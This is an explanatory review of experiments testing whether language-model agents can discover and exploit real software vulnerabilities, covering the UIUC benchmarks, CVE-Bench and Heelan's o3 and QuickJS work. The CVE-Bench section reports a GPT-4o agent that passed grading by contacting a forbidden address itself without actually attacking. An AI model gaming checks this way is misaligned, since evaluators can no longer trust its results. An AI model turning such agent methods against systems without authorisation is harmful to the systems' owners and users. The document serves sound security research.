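# Experiments on whether language models can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities

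## Finding a flaw and exploiting it: why the difference matters

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something it shouldn't, such as hand over private data or run an intruder's code. Since 2024, academics and independent researchers have tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can find vulnerabilities in real software and turn them into working attacks. The best-known tests are those in the 2024 papers from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) and one from 2025 in which Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the kernel of the Linux operating system.

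These tests measure two abilities, discovery and exploitation. Discovery means finding a vulnerability without being pointed to it. Exploitation means turning a vulnerability into a working attack, called an exploit. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and the two abilities help different people at different times.

### From mistake to patch

A programming mistake may sit in released software for years before anyone notices it. If a researcher with no wish to attack anybody finds it, she first validates the flaw, usually by producing an input that triggers it, because many suspected vulnerabilities are not real (false positives). She then reports it to the software's maintainers, who judge how urgent it is and write, test and release a patch. The flaw usually gets a number and a short description in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known vulnerabilities. Finally, users install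 the patch or put it off.

Researchers customarily keep the details of a flaw private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, while the maintainers work on a fix. Getting the patch installed can take longer than that. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a study of enterprises in which a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

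An attacker may find the flaw before the researcher does and use it in secret, while neither the vendor nor the users know about it. He may find it independently, or hear of it through a leak, while the maintainers are still writing the patch. Or he may wait for the patch, compare the old version of the code with the new one to work out where the fault was, and attack machines that haven't been patched. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were already doing this two decades ago. Even an installed patch may not fully remove the vulnerability. In another study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to do so.

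### One-days, zero-days and repeated attempts

A one-day vulnerability (some papers write "n-day") is publicly known but not yet patched on the target. An experiment on one-days mostly tests exploitation, since the model can read the CVE entry first. But Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, so the attacker has to reconstruct the steps.

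"Zero-day" has two meanings, and confusing them makes some results look more impressive than they are. Strictly, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, who have therefore had zero days to fix it. In several benchmarks, it is a known flaw whose description the experimenters withhold from the model. Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can grade against it. But they chose the software because it contained a known flaw, and the model may have read about that flaw in its training data. Strict zero-days are harder to test for, but finding one is much better evidence that a model can discover flaws.

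Most of the experiments use agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a browser. The model issues a command, receives the output and issues the next command, until it succeeds or runs out of budget. The program around the model can be short, and the UIUC group's agent for exploiting one-day vulnerabilities took only 91 lines of code.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers often report pass@5, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts. It is never lower than the single-attempt success rate and is sometimes much higher. In the test by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 had a pass@5 of 86.7%, or 13 of 15 vulnerabilities, though only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the expected pass@5 would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The actual figure was a little lower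 because the chance of success varied between tasks, and the agent failed two of them on every attempt.

The most relevant success rate depends on the task. Attackers can usually tell whether an exploit has worked, so if they can retry without being noticed, they lose little beyond the computing bill, and pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) is a fairly good measure of what they can do. Retrying a search for unknown flaws takes more work, because someone has to check which of the reports from all five runs are real.

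### Who gains from which ability

Better discovery of flaws is mostly good for defenders who own the code and can fix it. They can search the full source before release and patch the flaws they find. An attacker with the same tool can also search for flaws and keep them secret.

Finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and flaws found by people outside a project may go unfixed. This was true before language models arrived. According to figures that Lbath and colleagues compiled, developers fixed 71% of reports from OSS-Fuzz within 90 days. This service tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs and is built into the projects' own workflow. The share was 26% for syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel in a similar way and sends its reports to the maintainers in bulk. The two programs differ in other ways, so how they report flaws can't explain the whole gap.

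Better exploitation mostly helps attackers, because writing an exploit has traditionally taken skilled people some time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined the records of one professional group and found that it took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, with almost a third finished within a week. Those exploits were for secret flaws, but attackers must do the same kind of work to turn a published patch into an attack on people who haven't installed it. The work required also affects how many attackers join in. Rescorla cites earlier work in which intrusions stayed fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was public, and rose dramatically once a tool to exploit it was available. If most of this labour were removed, the slow installation of patches would become much more dangerous.

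Exploitation also helps defenders. A working exploit is about the best proof that a reported flaw is real, so a maintainer with a hundred reports can use a tool that tries to exploit each reported flaw to decide which to fix first.

Rescorla put the trade-off into a small model, which turns out to be useful here although he wrote it long before any of this. Take a researcher who has just found a flaw and must decide whether to disclose it. Write C_pub for the cost of the attacks that follow a public disclosure and C_priv for the cost of the secret attacks that come before one. If she discloses, the world pays C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, the world pays nothing. If she keeps quiet and an attacker finds it, the world pays for the secret attacks and then, once they come to light, for the public ones as well. With p as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure lowers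 the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

For disclosure to be worthwhile, secret attacks have to do more damage than public ones at p = 0.5, and more than nine times as much at p = 0.1.

In Rescorla's model, better discovery raises p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws quickly. Better exploitation raises C_pub, the damage from attacks after disclosure, and Rescorla noted that faster attacks built from patches make disclosure less attractive. Better exploitation may also raise C_priv, the damage from secret attacks before disclosure, since a secret attacker needs an exploit too, so the net effect depends on which of the two grows more. Automatic patching lowers C_pub. The model leaves out a good deal, including the option of fixing a flaw without telling anyone, which is hard when the code is public.

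### Sparse or dense

Whether that inequality holds depends on p, which depends on how many flaws a program has. Two people searching a program with only a few flaws will tend to find the same ones, but if there are thousands, they mostly won't.

Schneier (2014) argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that whether the US government should stockpile vulnerabilities for its own use or have them fixed depends on how common they are. If vulnerabilities are sparse, he reasoned, every one that defenders find and fix improves security, because few are left for anyone else to find. If they are "plentiful", Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones Americans find barely hinders the Chinese. Later that year, a post on the security mailing list Dailydave rephrased the question as whether vulnerabilities are "dense or sparse", and "dense" became the usual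 term.

Fixing a given number of flaws hinders an attacker less when the program has more of them. Suppose defenders find and fix 15 flaws, and an attacker then finds 10 of the original flaws at random. If the program started with 20 flaws, a quarter remain unfixed, so the attacker can expect to use 2.5 of the 10. If it started with 2,000, then 1,985 remain, and the attacker can expect to use about 9.9 of the 10.

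Even in the sparse case, the defender is less safe than the example suggests. An attacker often needs only one flaw, and the chance that all 10 of the attacker's flaws are among the 15 fixed ones is under 2%. The example also assumes that fixing a flaw protects every machine. On a machine whose owner hasn't installed the patches, all 10 flaws still work, and the patches have revealed 15 flaws to anyone able to exploit them.

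The most important assumption is that both sides find flaws randomly and independently. Rescorla likewise assumed that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found, which he thought roughly right because different researchers probe different parts of a program. But if both sides run the same model in the same way, they could find flaws in the same order. In that case, if the defenders go first and fix 15, the attacker's 10 are all among them and none is usable, whether the program had 20 flaws or 2,000. If the attacker goes first, he has 10 usable flaws until the defenders find and fix them. The outcome then depends on who searches first and how fast patches get installed, and the total number of flaws hardly matters. Real runs vary, and users differ in their prompts and budgets, so the truth presumably lies somewhere between full overlap and independence, but experiments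 are needed to show where.

Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but still favoured fixing almost all of them. Some flaws are easier to find than others, he argued, so when one person finds a flaw, another is likely to find it soon. Heartbleed, a serious hole in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argued that enough work can clean up a particular program, such as OpenSSL or the Chrome browser, but that the world contains an enormous amount of code, which changes all the time. This seems plausible, and it means that vulnerabilities may be sparse in a browser but plentiful across all the software on a company's network.

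### What the studies before AI found

If flaws are sparse, fixing them should deplete the supply in a given piece of software. Rescorla tested this using the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a NIST index of vulnerabilities. He counted the flaws found each quarter in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, starting from each product's release. Neither a linear fit nor an exponential decay fit showed a significant trend for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he knew would exaggerate depletion, gave a half-life of around two and a half years at best, and he could not rule out that there was no depletion. He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort.

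The weak point was the data, because ICAT often failed to record that older versions of a program also contained a flaw. This made it hard to tell when the flaw had entered the code. Ozment (2005) collected better dates for the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 and found signs of depletion, though he called the result inconclusive. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter then went through OpenBSD's version history by hand, covering seven and a half years and fifteen releases. They concentrated on flaws that were already present at the start. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they used a statistical model to estimate that 67.6% had been found by the end. If our imaginary attacker had drawn his 10 flaws at random from that original pool, about three would have stayed usable.

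The decline is real but slow. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. OpenBSD is also a favourable case because its developers had long put security first. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because a decline would be unlikely elsewhere if none appeared there. Neither they nor Rescorla could measure how hard people were looking, so fewer reports may mean either that there were fewer flaws or that fewer people were searching.

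Later work has not settled the question. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD series to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found both becoming less vulnerable. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found no evidence that the rate of fixes was falling in Mozilla's software or in two Apache web servers. These results may mean that sustained effort can deplete the flaws in old, unchanged code, while new code keeps adding others.

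A more direct way to estimate p is to check how often two parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart had access to the records of a private group that developed exploits for more than 200 zero-days over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. Ablon and Bogart say that a low overlap fits equally well with flaws being dense and with flaws being few and very hard to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also pointed out that the figures cover flaws that became public, whereas the worry about stockpiles is that an adversary finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

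*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported higher rediscovery rates of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. So p seems to vary a lot with the software and who is searching it.

All these rates come from people with different habits and tools. The 90-day custom relies on the rates being low. If fewer than one secret flaw in a hundred comes out independently in that time, waiting for a patch carries little risk. That risk could grow if many people search for flaws with a few similar models. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the web programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The maintainers of Linux now ask people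 to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

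## Controlled tests by the UIUC group, and their critics

In April 2024, Kang's group reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited most of a small set of one-day vulnerabilities without human help. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the argument over what they measured still matters. The group later built two more tests, and the scores differ so widely across the three that the details of each set-up matter.

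### Fifteen known flaws

Fang and colleagues collected 15 flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications. They excluded many others that they could not reproduce because components were missing or descriptions were vague. For each flaw, they ran the vulnerable program in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and gave the agent the CVE description and tools that included a terminal and web search.

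The UIUC group tested ten models in the same agent. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none, and neither did ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source security tools. Some of GPT-4's successes took several steps. In one, the agent browsed an online shop, placed a test order, and then wrote and ran its own program to exploit a timing error.

A run cost $3.52 on average, and 40% of runs succeeded, so a working exploit cost $8.80 (3.52 / 0.40). A human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

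When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. They concluded that "uncovering a vulnerability is more difficult than exploiting it". Their data only partly support this. Without a description, the agent failed to identify the right flaw in ten cases, but it also exploited only one of the five flaws it did identify. At the success rate it achieved with descriptions, it should have exploited four of those five.

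That comparison is a little unfair. The five identifications are also counted over five attempts, and an agent that identified a flaw in only one of them had only one chance to exploit it. At the 40% single-attempt rate, the expected result is two successes out of five, and one or none would occur about a third of the time. Five cases are too few to settle the question. The description may also have helped with exploitation, since it gives the agent some information about where the flaw is and something to search the web for.

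Fang and colleagues also reported that the agent identified 55.6% of the flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. That percentage is impossible with the 11 such flaws they counted, since five out of 11 is 45.5% and six is 54.5%. Five out of nine is 55.6%, so they may have used a different count for this figure.

Memorised training data can't explain the main result. The agent failed on only two flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least nine of the 11 later ones. But it had web search, so it could have looked up information it hadn't memorised.

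### Rohlf's objections

Later that month, the security researcher Chris Rohlf looked for exploits that the agent could have copied. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) reported finding public ones for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) linked to them in its entries on the flaws. Rohlf then gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits supply. He concluded that the agent was useful automation, an "intelligent scanner and crawler", but not evidence that GPT-4 can write exploits.

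Rohlf showed that the agent could have copied its exploits, but not that it did. He found no public exploit for four of the flaws, and the agent failed on only two, so it succeeded on at least two of those four. Detailed write-ups of them may still have existed. His own trial covered a single flaw. Records of the agent's runs would show whether it copied its exploits, but Fang and colleagues did not publish them or their code and prompts.

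The UIUC group withheld its prompts for ethical reasons. It had shown its findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked it not to release the prompts publicly, so the group offered them only on request. Rohlf replied that publishing them would have put nobody at risk, because attackers probably have similar tools already, and that secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning what they need to know. Whoever is right about the danger, withholding the prompts kept outsiders from checking what most needed checking.

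Whether an attacking agent wrote its exploit or downloaded it makes little difference to someone running an unpatched server, but it matters a great deal for what the experiment shows about exploitation. An agent that copies an exploit saves none of the weeks of labour that Ablon and Bogart measured, because somebody else has already done that work. It saves only the smaller job of finding, adapting and running the exploit. The 87% success rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could attack known flaws cheaply, but weak evidence that it could develop exploits.

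Rohlf also made the wider claim that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex or novel flaws. That was fair in 2024 but is now out of date. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model built eight working exploits by itself from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser.

Neither of the group's two later papers cites Rohlf, but both meet some of his objections.

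### A team of agents

The first of them, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), which the group had circulated as a preprint in June 2024, addressed the task at which the 2024 agent had failed, exploiting a vulnerability without a description of it. The researchers thought that a single agent does badly at this for two reasons. The text it collects soon exceeds what the model can handle, and once the agent has started on one kind of attack, it has trouble switching to another.

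So the researchers divided the work among several agents in a system called HPTSA. A planner explores the website and decides which kinds of flaw to look for and on which pages. A manager then chooses which of six other agents to run, collects their results, and either reruns the same agents with more detailed instructions or runs different ones. Four of the six specialize in one common type of web flaw each, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist. The researchers also gave these six agents reference documents, such as tutorials on a particular type of flaw.

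The test set was 14 flaws in open-source web applications, all of medium severity or higher and all published after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used. The team of agents exploited 42% of them within five attempts, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. Over five attempts, its success rate was twice that of a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws. Per attempt, it was 4.3 times as high, which is the ratio the paper's headline uses. The earlier agent, when given the descriptions, still outperformed the team by a factor of 1.8 over five attempts. ZAP, Metasploit and MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, exploited none of the flaws.

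Zhu and colleagues then tested which parts of the system mattered. Replacing the specialists with one generic agent halved the success rate, and removing the documents halved the success rate per attempt. When they removed the planning structure and called specialists at random, the single-attempt rate fell 13-fold, to about one success in 70 attempts. Most of the gain therefore came from deciding where to look and what to try next, which suggests that the single agent was limited more by the search than by the attack itself.

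All 14 "zero-days" were known flaws with the description withheld, and the researchers supplied further information when an attack needed it, such as a user account. The agents failed on two flaws partly because nothing visible on the site led to the vulnerable address. While testing a content-management program, the agents once found a flaw other than the one in the CVE, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether anyone already knew of it.

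The published version adds three models to those in the preprint, all released after June 2024. Two of them, the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, exploited none of the vulnerabilities. The third, OpenAI's o3, is a much stronger reasoner than GPT-4, but its success rate over five attempts was only 36%, which probably means it exploited one flaw fewer than GPT-4. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the site. The same documents had helped GPT-4, so testing a newer model in an agent system tuned to an older one can underestimate the newer model's abilities.

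At $4.39 per attempt and an 18% success rate, each success cost an average of $24.40, nearly three times the one-day figure. The researchers compared this with $75 for an expert, assuming an hour and a half of work.

In this experiment, the researchers checked that the agents didn't look the flaws up online, which was Rohlf's main objection. His complaint about secrecy still applies, because the group again withheld its code and prompts at OpenAI's request.

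### CVE-Bench

In March 2025 the group released *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a larger test with public code and data. It uses 40 critical-rated flaws in free, open-source web applications, nearly all from a six-week window in May and June 2024. The group still dropped flaws it couldn't reproduce, but a date window leaves less room for picking convenient cases.

An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals: making the site unresponsive, reading files, creating a file, reading the database, changing the database, logging in as the administrator, raising an ordinary user's privileges, or making the server send a request to a forbidden address. A program alongside each application checks the result automatically. The researchers took between 5 and 24 hours to set up one application and reproduce its exploit. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $250 to $1,200.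 The 2024 estimate of $25 for a human looks low by comparison, although much of the time presumably went into building the test environment.

They ran three agents on GPT-4o: the team described above, with a better tool for database attacks; a simpler agent from an earlier benchmark; and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. In five attempts, the best agents exploited about 10% of the flaws without descriptions (zero-day) and 13% with them (one-day). The paper's introduction also gives 13% for one-day, but its results section gives 13% for zero-day and 25% for one-day. I use the lower pair, which comes from a later compilation in *CyberEvolver* by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026). Kang also put the zero-day figure at 10%, in a talk with the same title as the paper, *CVE-Bench*.

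On CVE-Bench, the gap between scores with and without a description of the flaw almost vanished. In 2024 the description had raised GPT-4's score from 1 flaw in 15 to 13, but on CVE-Bench it raised the best score only from 4 in 40 to 5. The gap narrowed mainly because the score with descriptions fell from 87% to 13%, a drop far too large to be chance even in samples this small. Discovery hardly improved, with the score without descriptions rising only from 7% to 10%. If the results section's higher figures are right, the score with descriptions fell to 25%, and the conclusion is the same.

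The choice of flaws probably explains much of the fall. When Kang presented the benchmark, he contrasted its results with earlier tests in which agents had seemed able to handle 60% of real flaws, but on unrepresentative test sets. The team of agents, for example, had exploited 42% of the group's earlier set, but no agent exploited more than about 10% of CVE-Bench without descriptions of the flaws. The underlying model had also changed, so the choice of flaws may not account for all of the difference.

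The grading also makes descriptions less useful. Any route to any of the eight goals counts, so an agent may succeed through an easier flaw than the one in the CVE, and a description can steer it away from the easier one. AutoGPT scored higher without descriptions. In a payroll program, it broke in through the login form, which was unrelated to the listed flaw. Older software also did some of the searching. Database access made up 68% of the team's successes without descriptions, largely because of sqlmap, a conventional tool that finds and exploits database flaws automatically.

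### From 10% to 90%

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes several ways in which agents could pass automatic grading without a real attack. In three tasks, an agent could contact the forbidden address itself instead of making the web application do it, and a GPT-4o agent did so consistently. In nine others, the grader accepted a command in the database's log as proof of an attack even if the database had never executed it. Two tasks counted a failed login as a success, and one left the administrator's page open to anyone.

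Correcting the first fault lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and correcting the second lowered them by up to 32.5%. These can't be percentage points across the whole benchmark, because nine tasks are only 22.5% of 40, so the reductions must be relative or refer to a subset. The benchmark may also undercount successful attacks. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reported that the grader sometimes crashed and that the benchmark recorded the crash as a failed attack, though he runs a company whose agent lost points that way.

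The highest published score predates these corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90% of the tasks in February 2026 and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 87%. OpenAI gave the models no descriptions or source code and averaged single attempts over three runs, so the fair comparison is with the original single-attempt rate of 8%.

| Agent or model | Benchmark version | Description given | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
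|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o agents, March 2025 | Original | No | 8% | 10% (5 attempts) |
| Best GPT-4o agents, March 2025 | Original | Yes | 7% | 12.5% (5 attempts) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 1.0, 34 of 40 tasks | No | 90% | Not reported |
| Kimi-K2.5, simple agent, 2026 | 2.1 | No | 18.3% | 20% (16 attempts) |
| Kimi-K2.5, simple agent, 2026 | 2.1 | Yes | 26.1% | 37.5% (16 attempts) |

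OpenAI left out six tasks because of technical problems. Counting all six as failures would lower the success rate to about 77%. Loose grading could lower it more. If GPT-5.3-Codex had wrongly received credit on all 15 of the tasks with the faults listed above, it would have about 16 real successes in 34, or 46%. The true rate could be lower still, because Fan and colleagues found that the grader could also mistake changes that the web publishing program WordPress makes while starting up for an attack.

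A new model could also have seen the flaws and the benchmark in training, since by February 2026 the flaws had been public for about 20 months and the benchmark for nearly a year. Version 1.0 contained fixed secrets, which the group later replaced with freshly generated ones for this reason. The rise from 8% to 90% is too large for grading faults alone to explain, particularly as the earlier agents could exploit some of the same faults, but it remains unclear how much of the rise reflects better hacking.

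Scores on the corrected benchmark are much lower, though they come from different models. Fan and colleagues tested four open models on version 2.1, which also replaces simple file uploads with a stricter goal. The best of them, Kimi-K2.5, solved 18.3% of the tasks in a single attempt without descriptions. Their system, which rewrites an agent's instructions and tools after each failure on a target, raised Kimi-K2.5's score to 37.5% without descriptions and 45% with them, using up to 16 attempts. Until someone runs a leading closed model on the corrected version, it will be unclear how much of the gap to 90% comes from the model and how much from the test.

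Sixteen attempts raise Kimi-K2.5's score by 11 points over a single attempt when it has a description of the vulnerability, but barely raise it when it doesn't. Repeated attempts seem to help mainly when an agent has been told what to look for, which fits the 2024 view that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. However, OpenAI reports that its tests of the newer GPT-5.6 suggest the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks.

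## Sean Heelan's experiments on unknown flaws

The security researcher Sean Heelan worked with flaws that nobody had reported, whereas the UIUC group tested agents on flaws that were already public. Heelan's first experiment, in May 2025, tested whether language models could find flaws, and his second, in January 2026, tested whether they could exploit them.

### A known flaw as a test

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a search that began as a benchmark. Heelan had been reviewing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, by hand and had found a flaw in the code that logs users in. When OpenAI released o3, he used this flaw, now CVE-2025-37778, to test how well the model could analyse code. He sent o3 a prompt and some source code rather than building an agent, and o3 returned a report without using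 any tools.

The flaw is a use-after-free. A program reserves a block of memory to store data and releases the block when it has finished. If another part of the program keeps using the block after that, it may read other data there, possibly chosen by an attacker. The program may then crash, or the attacker may take control of it. In ksmbd, the block held the record of which user had logged in.

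Heelan thought the flaw made a good test because it isn't obvious and attackers can reach this code over a network. To find it, o3 had to work out how a client could make the server release the record, notice that the server doesn't always replace it, and find code that uses the record afterwards. But Heelan thought he could explain the flaw to a colleague in ten minutes, and understanding it requires reading only about 3,300 lines of code.

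Heelan gave o3 the function that handles login requests, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that sets up and closes connections. An automated tool could select code by the same rule, but he chose three levels because that was deep enough to include everything relevant to the flaw, and the depth can't be chosen that way when the flaw is unknown. His prompt explained what ksmbd does, asked for use-after-free flaws, and urged o3 to report nothing rather than a false positive. He compared the wording to saying a prayer, and hadn't tested whether it helped.

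o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan counted another 66 runs in which it reported no flaw, and 28 false positives. These add up to 102, so perhaps a couple of runs produced more than one report, or he miscounted slightly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan described this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are too small to be sure of that. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about a fifth of the time. The lead over Sonnet 3.5 is much less likely to be due to chance.

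### The flaw nobody had reported

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the code for all of ksmbd's request handlers at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But in the other outputs he found a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, CVE-2025-37899, in the code that logs users out.

The new flaw appears only when two connections are active at the same time. The file-sharing protocol allows a client to attach a second connection to an existing login session, and both connections then use the same record of the user. When the first connection logs out, the server waits for that connection's requests to finish and then releases the record. It doesn't wait for the second connection, which may be halfway through a request that uses the record. The logout code looks reasonable if there is only one connection, so o3 had to consider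 what another connection might be doing at that moment.

NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) confirms that the flaw was real, gives essentially the same explanation, and links to the kernel developers' fixes. The flaw was a zero-day in the strict sense, unlike the "zero-days" in the UIUC tests.

The report also showed Heelan that his own fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had proposed that the server erase its reference to the record just after releasing it. The logout code already did that and was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the record between the two steps. When he went back to o3's reports on the first flaw, he saw that some contained the same mistake, while others included a warning that this kind of fix wouldn't be enough. He concluded that with o3's help he would, in theory, have fixed the flaw better, though he doubted that he would have read so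 many reports, most of them wrong, carefully enough to notice the warning.

Heelan's post shows that o3 found the flaw and wrote that an attacker could use it to run code inside the kernel, but neither o3 nor Heelan presented a working exploit.

### Repeated runs and false positives

With success rates this low, a search needs many runs to be likely to find a flaw. If each run independently has a chance p of finding the flaw, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 36 runs at o3's 8% rate on the selected code and 299 runs at the 1% rate on the larger input.

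The larger input also uses more tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per run, about 100,000 compared with 27,000 for the selected code. A search would therefore take about 30 million tokens with the larger input and 1 million with the selected code. On these figures, searching a program piece by piece uses fewer tokens unless there are more than about 30 pieces. But a model given one handler at a time may miss flaws like the second one, which depends on what several handlers do with the same record.

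One success in 100 runs is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. If it is 1%, somebody else who ran the same prompt 100 times would have a 63% chance of finding the same flaw. That would be far higher than the 5.7% a year rediscovery rate that Ablon and Bogart measured among human researchers. The 63% chance would apply only to people who pointed the same model at the same code, and the range of plausible rates is too wide to support a firmer conclusion.

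There is some evidence that different models also find the same flaws. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a team of agents that found two more remotely reachable flaws in ksmbd. A modified version of Qwen 3.5, a fairly small open model, found them after a couple of days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found the same two much faster. Neither was a use-after-free flaw, the kind Heelan's prompt had asked for, so his search had left serious flaws in ksmbd undiscovered.

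The main objection to the o3 result is the number of false positives. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio in the larger test at about 1 to 50. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each report, finding one real flaw would take more than eight hours of checking. That is worthwhile for a remotely reachable flaw in the Linux kernel, but only if the person running the search does the checking instead of sending all the reports to the maintainers. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB* pointed out that Heelan could pick out the real report because he knew this code so well. Another pointed out that many users of AI can't do this and are flooding open-source projects with bad reports.

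Heelan answered a similar complaint under his own post. He wrote that if the reports can be verified automatically, it doesn't matter if 99% of them are nonsense. He compared the model to a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps the few that break it. A commenter on Hacker News suggested how this could work for ksmbd. The kernel's developers already have a tool that detects memory errors as they happen, so an agent could keep trying inputs on the unmodified program until the tool detected an error.

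This answer is sound for many memory flaws, but Heelan hadn't built such a system for the o3 experiment and sorted the reports himself. The system could also discard a correct report if the flaw depends on the timing of two connections, because such a flaw may not appear during a test. It wouldn't detect flaws that involve no memory error, such as a website showing one customer another's invoices.

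Heelan also helped o3 by choosing ksmbd, explaining how it worked and naming the type of flaw to look for. A sceptical commenter was unsurprised that the new flaw resembled the one Heelan had started from, and both do involve releasing the same record too early. o3 therefore did not find the flaw unaided. But Heelan couldn't have pointed it to a flaw he didn't know existed, and in the second test he gave it all the request handlers, not a selection fitted to one flaw. The experiment is good evidence that o3 could help an expert discover flaws, but weaker evidence that it could replace the expert.

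### From a flaw to an exploit

Eight months later, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reported a test of exploitation. An agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown use-after-free flaw in QuickJS, a small interpreter (a program that runs code) for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. He then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for the flaw.

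According to *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical write-up, each agent received a report on the flaw, an input that triggered it, and ordinary programming tools, but no advice on how to write exploits. In most scenarios, he ran each model ten times with a budget of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. He made the scenarios progressively harder by turning on more of the standard defences against memory attacks or setting more demanding goals.

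The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across what Heelan's post counts as six scenarios, though the write-up describes seven. GPT-5.2 solved all of them and Opus 4.5 all but two. That makes Opus 4.5 look a little worse than it was, because Heelan never ran it on one of the two, the hardest scenario. He saved his money for GPT-5.2, which had done better on difficult tasks. In the other, Opus 4.5 failed all ten runs, but a model with a 25% chance of success per run would do that about one time in 18. Heelan says ten runs are too few to rank the models.

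Most of the successful runs took less than an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. Heelan ran four agents on it in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150. The professionals in Ablon and Bogart's study typically needed weeks, though their targets were different.

This is much better evidence of exploitation than the UIUC group's one-day result, because the QuickJS flaw had no public exploits for the agents to copy. Heelan also published his code, his prompts and the agents' output, so others can check what happened. *AI and Security*, from the German technology site heise online, praised him for this and contrasted his work with reports that readers must take entirely on trust.

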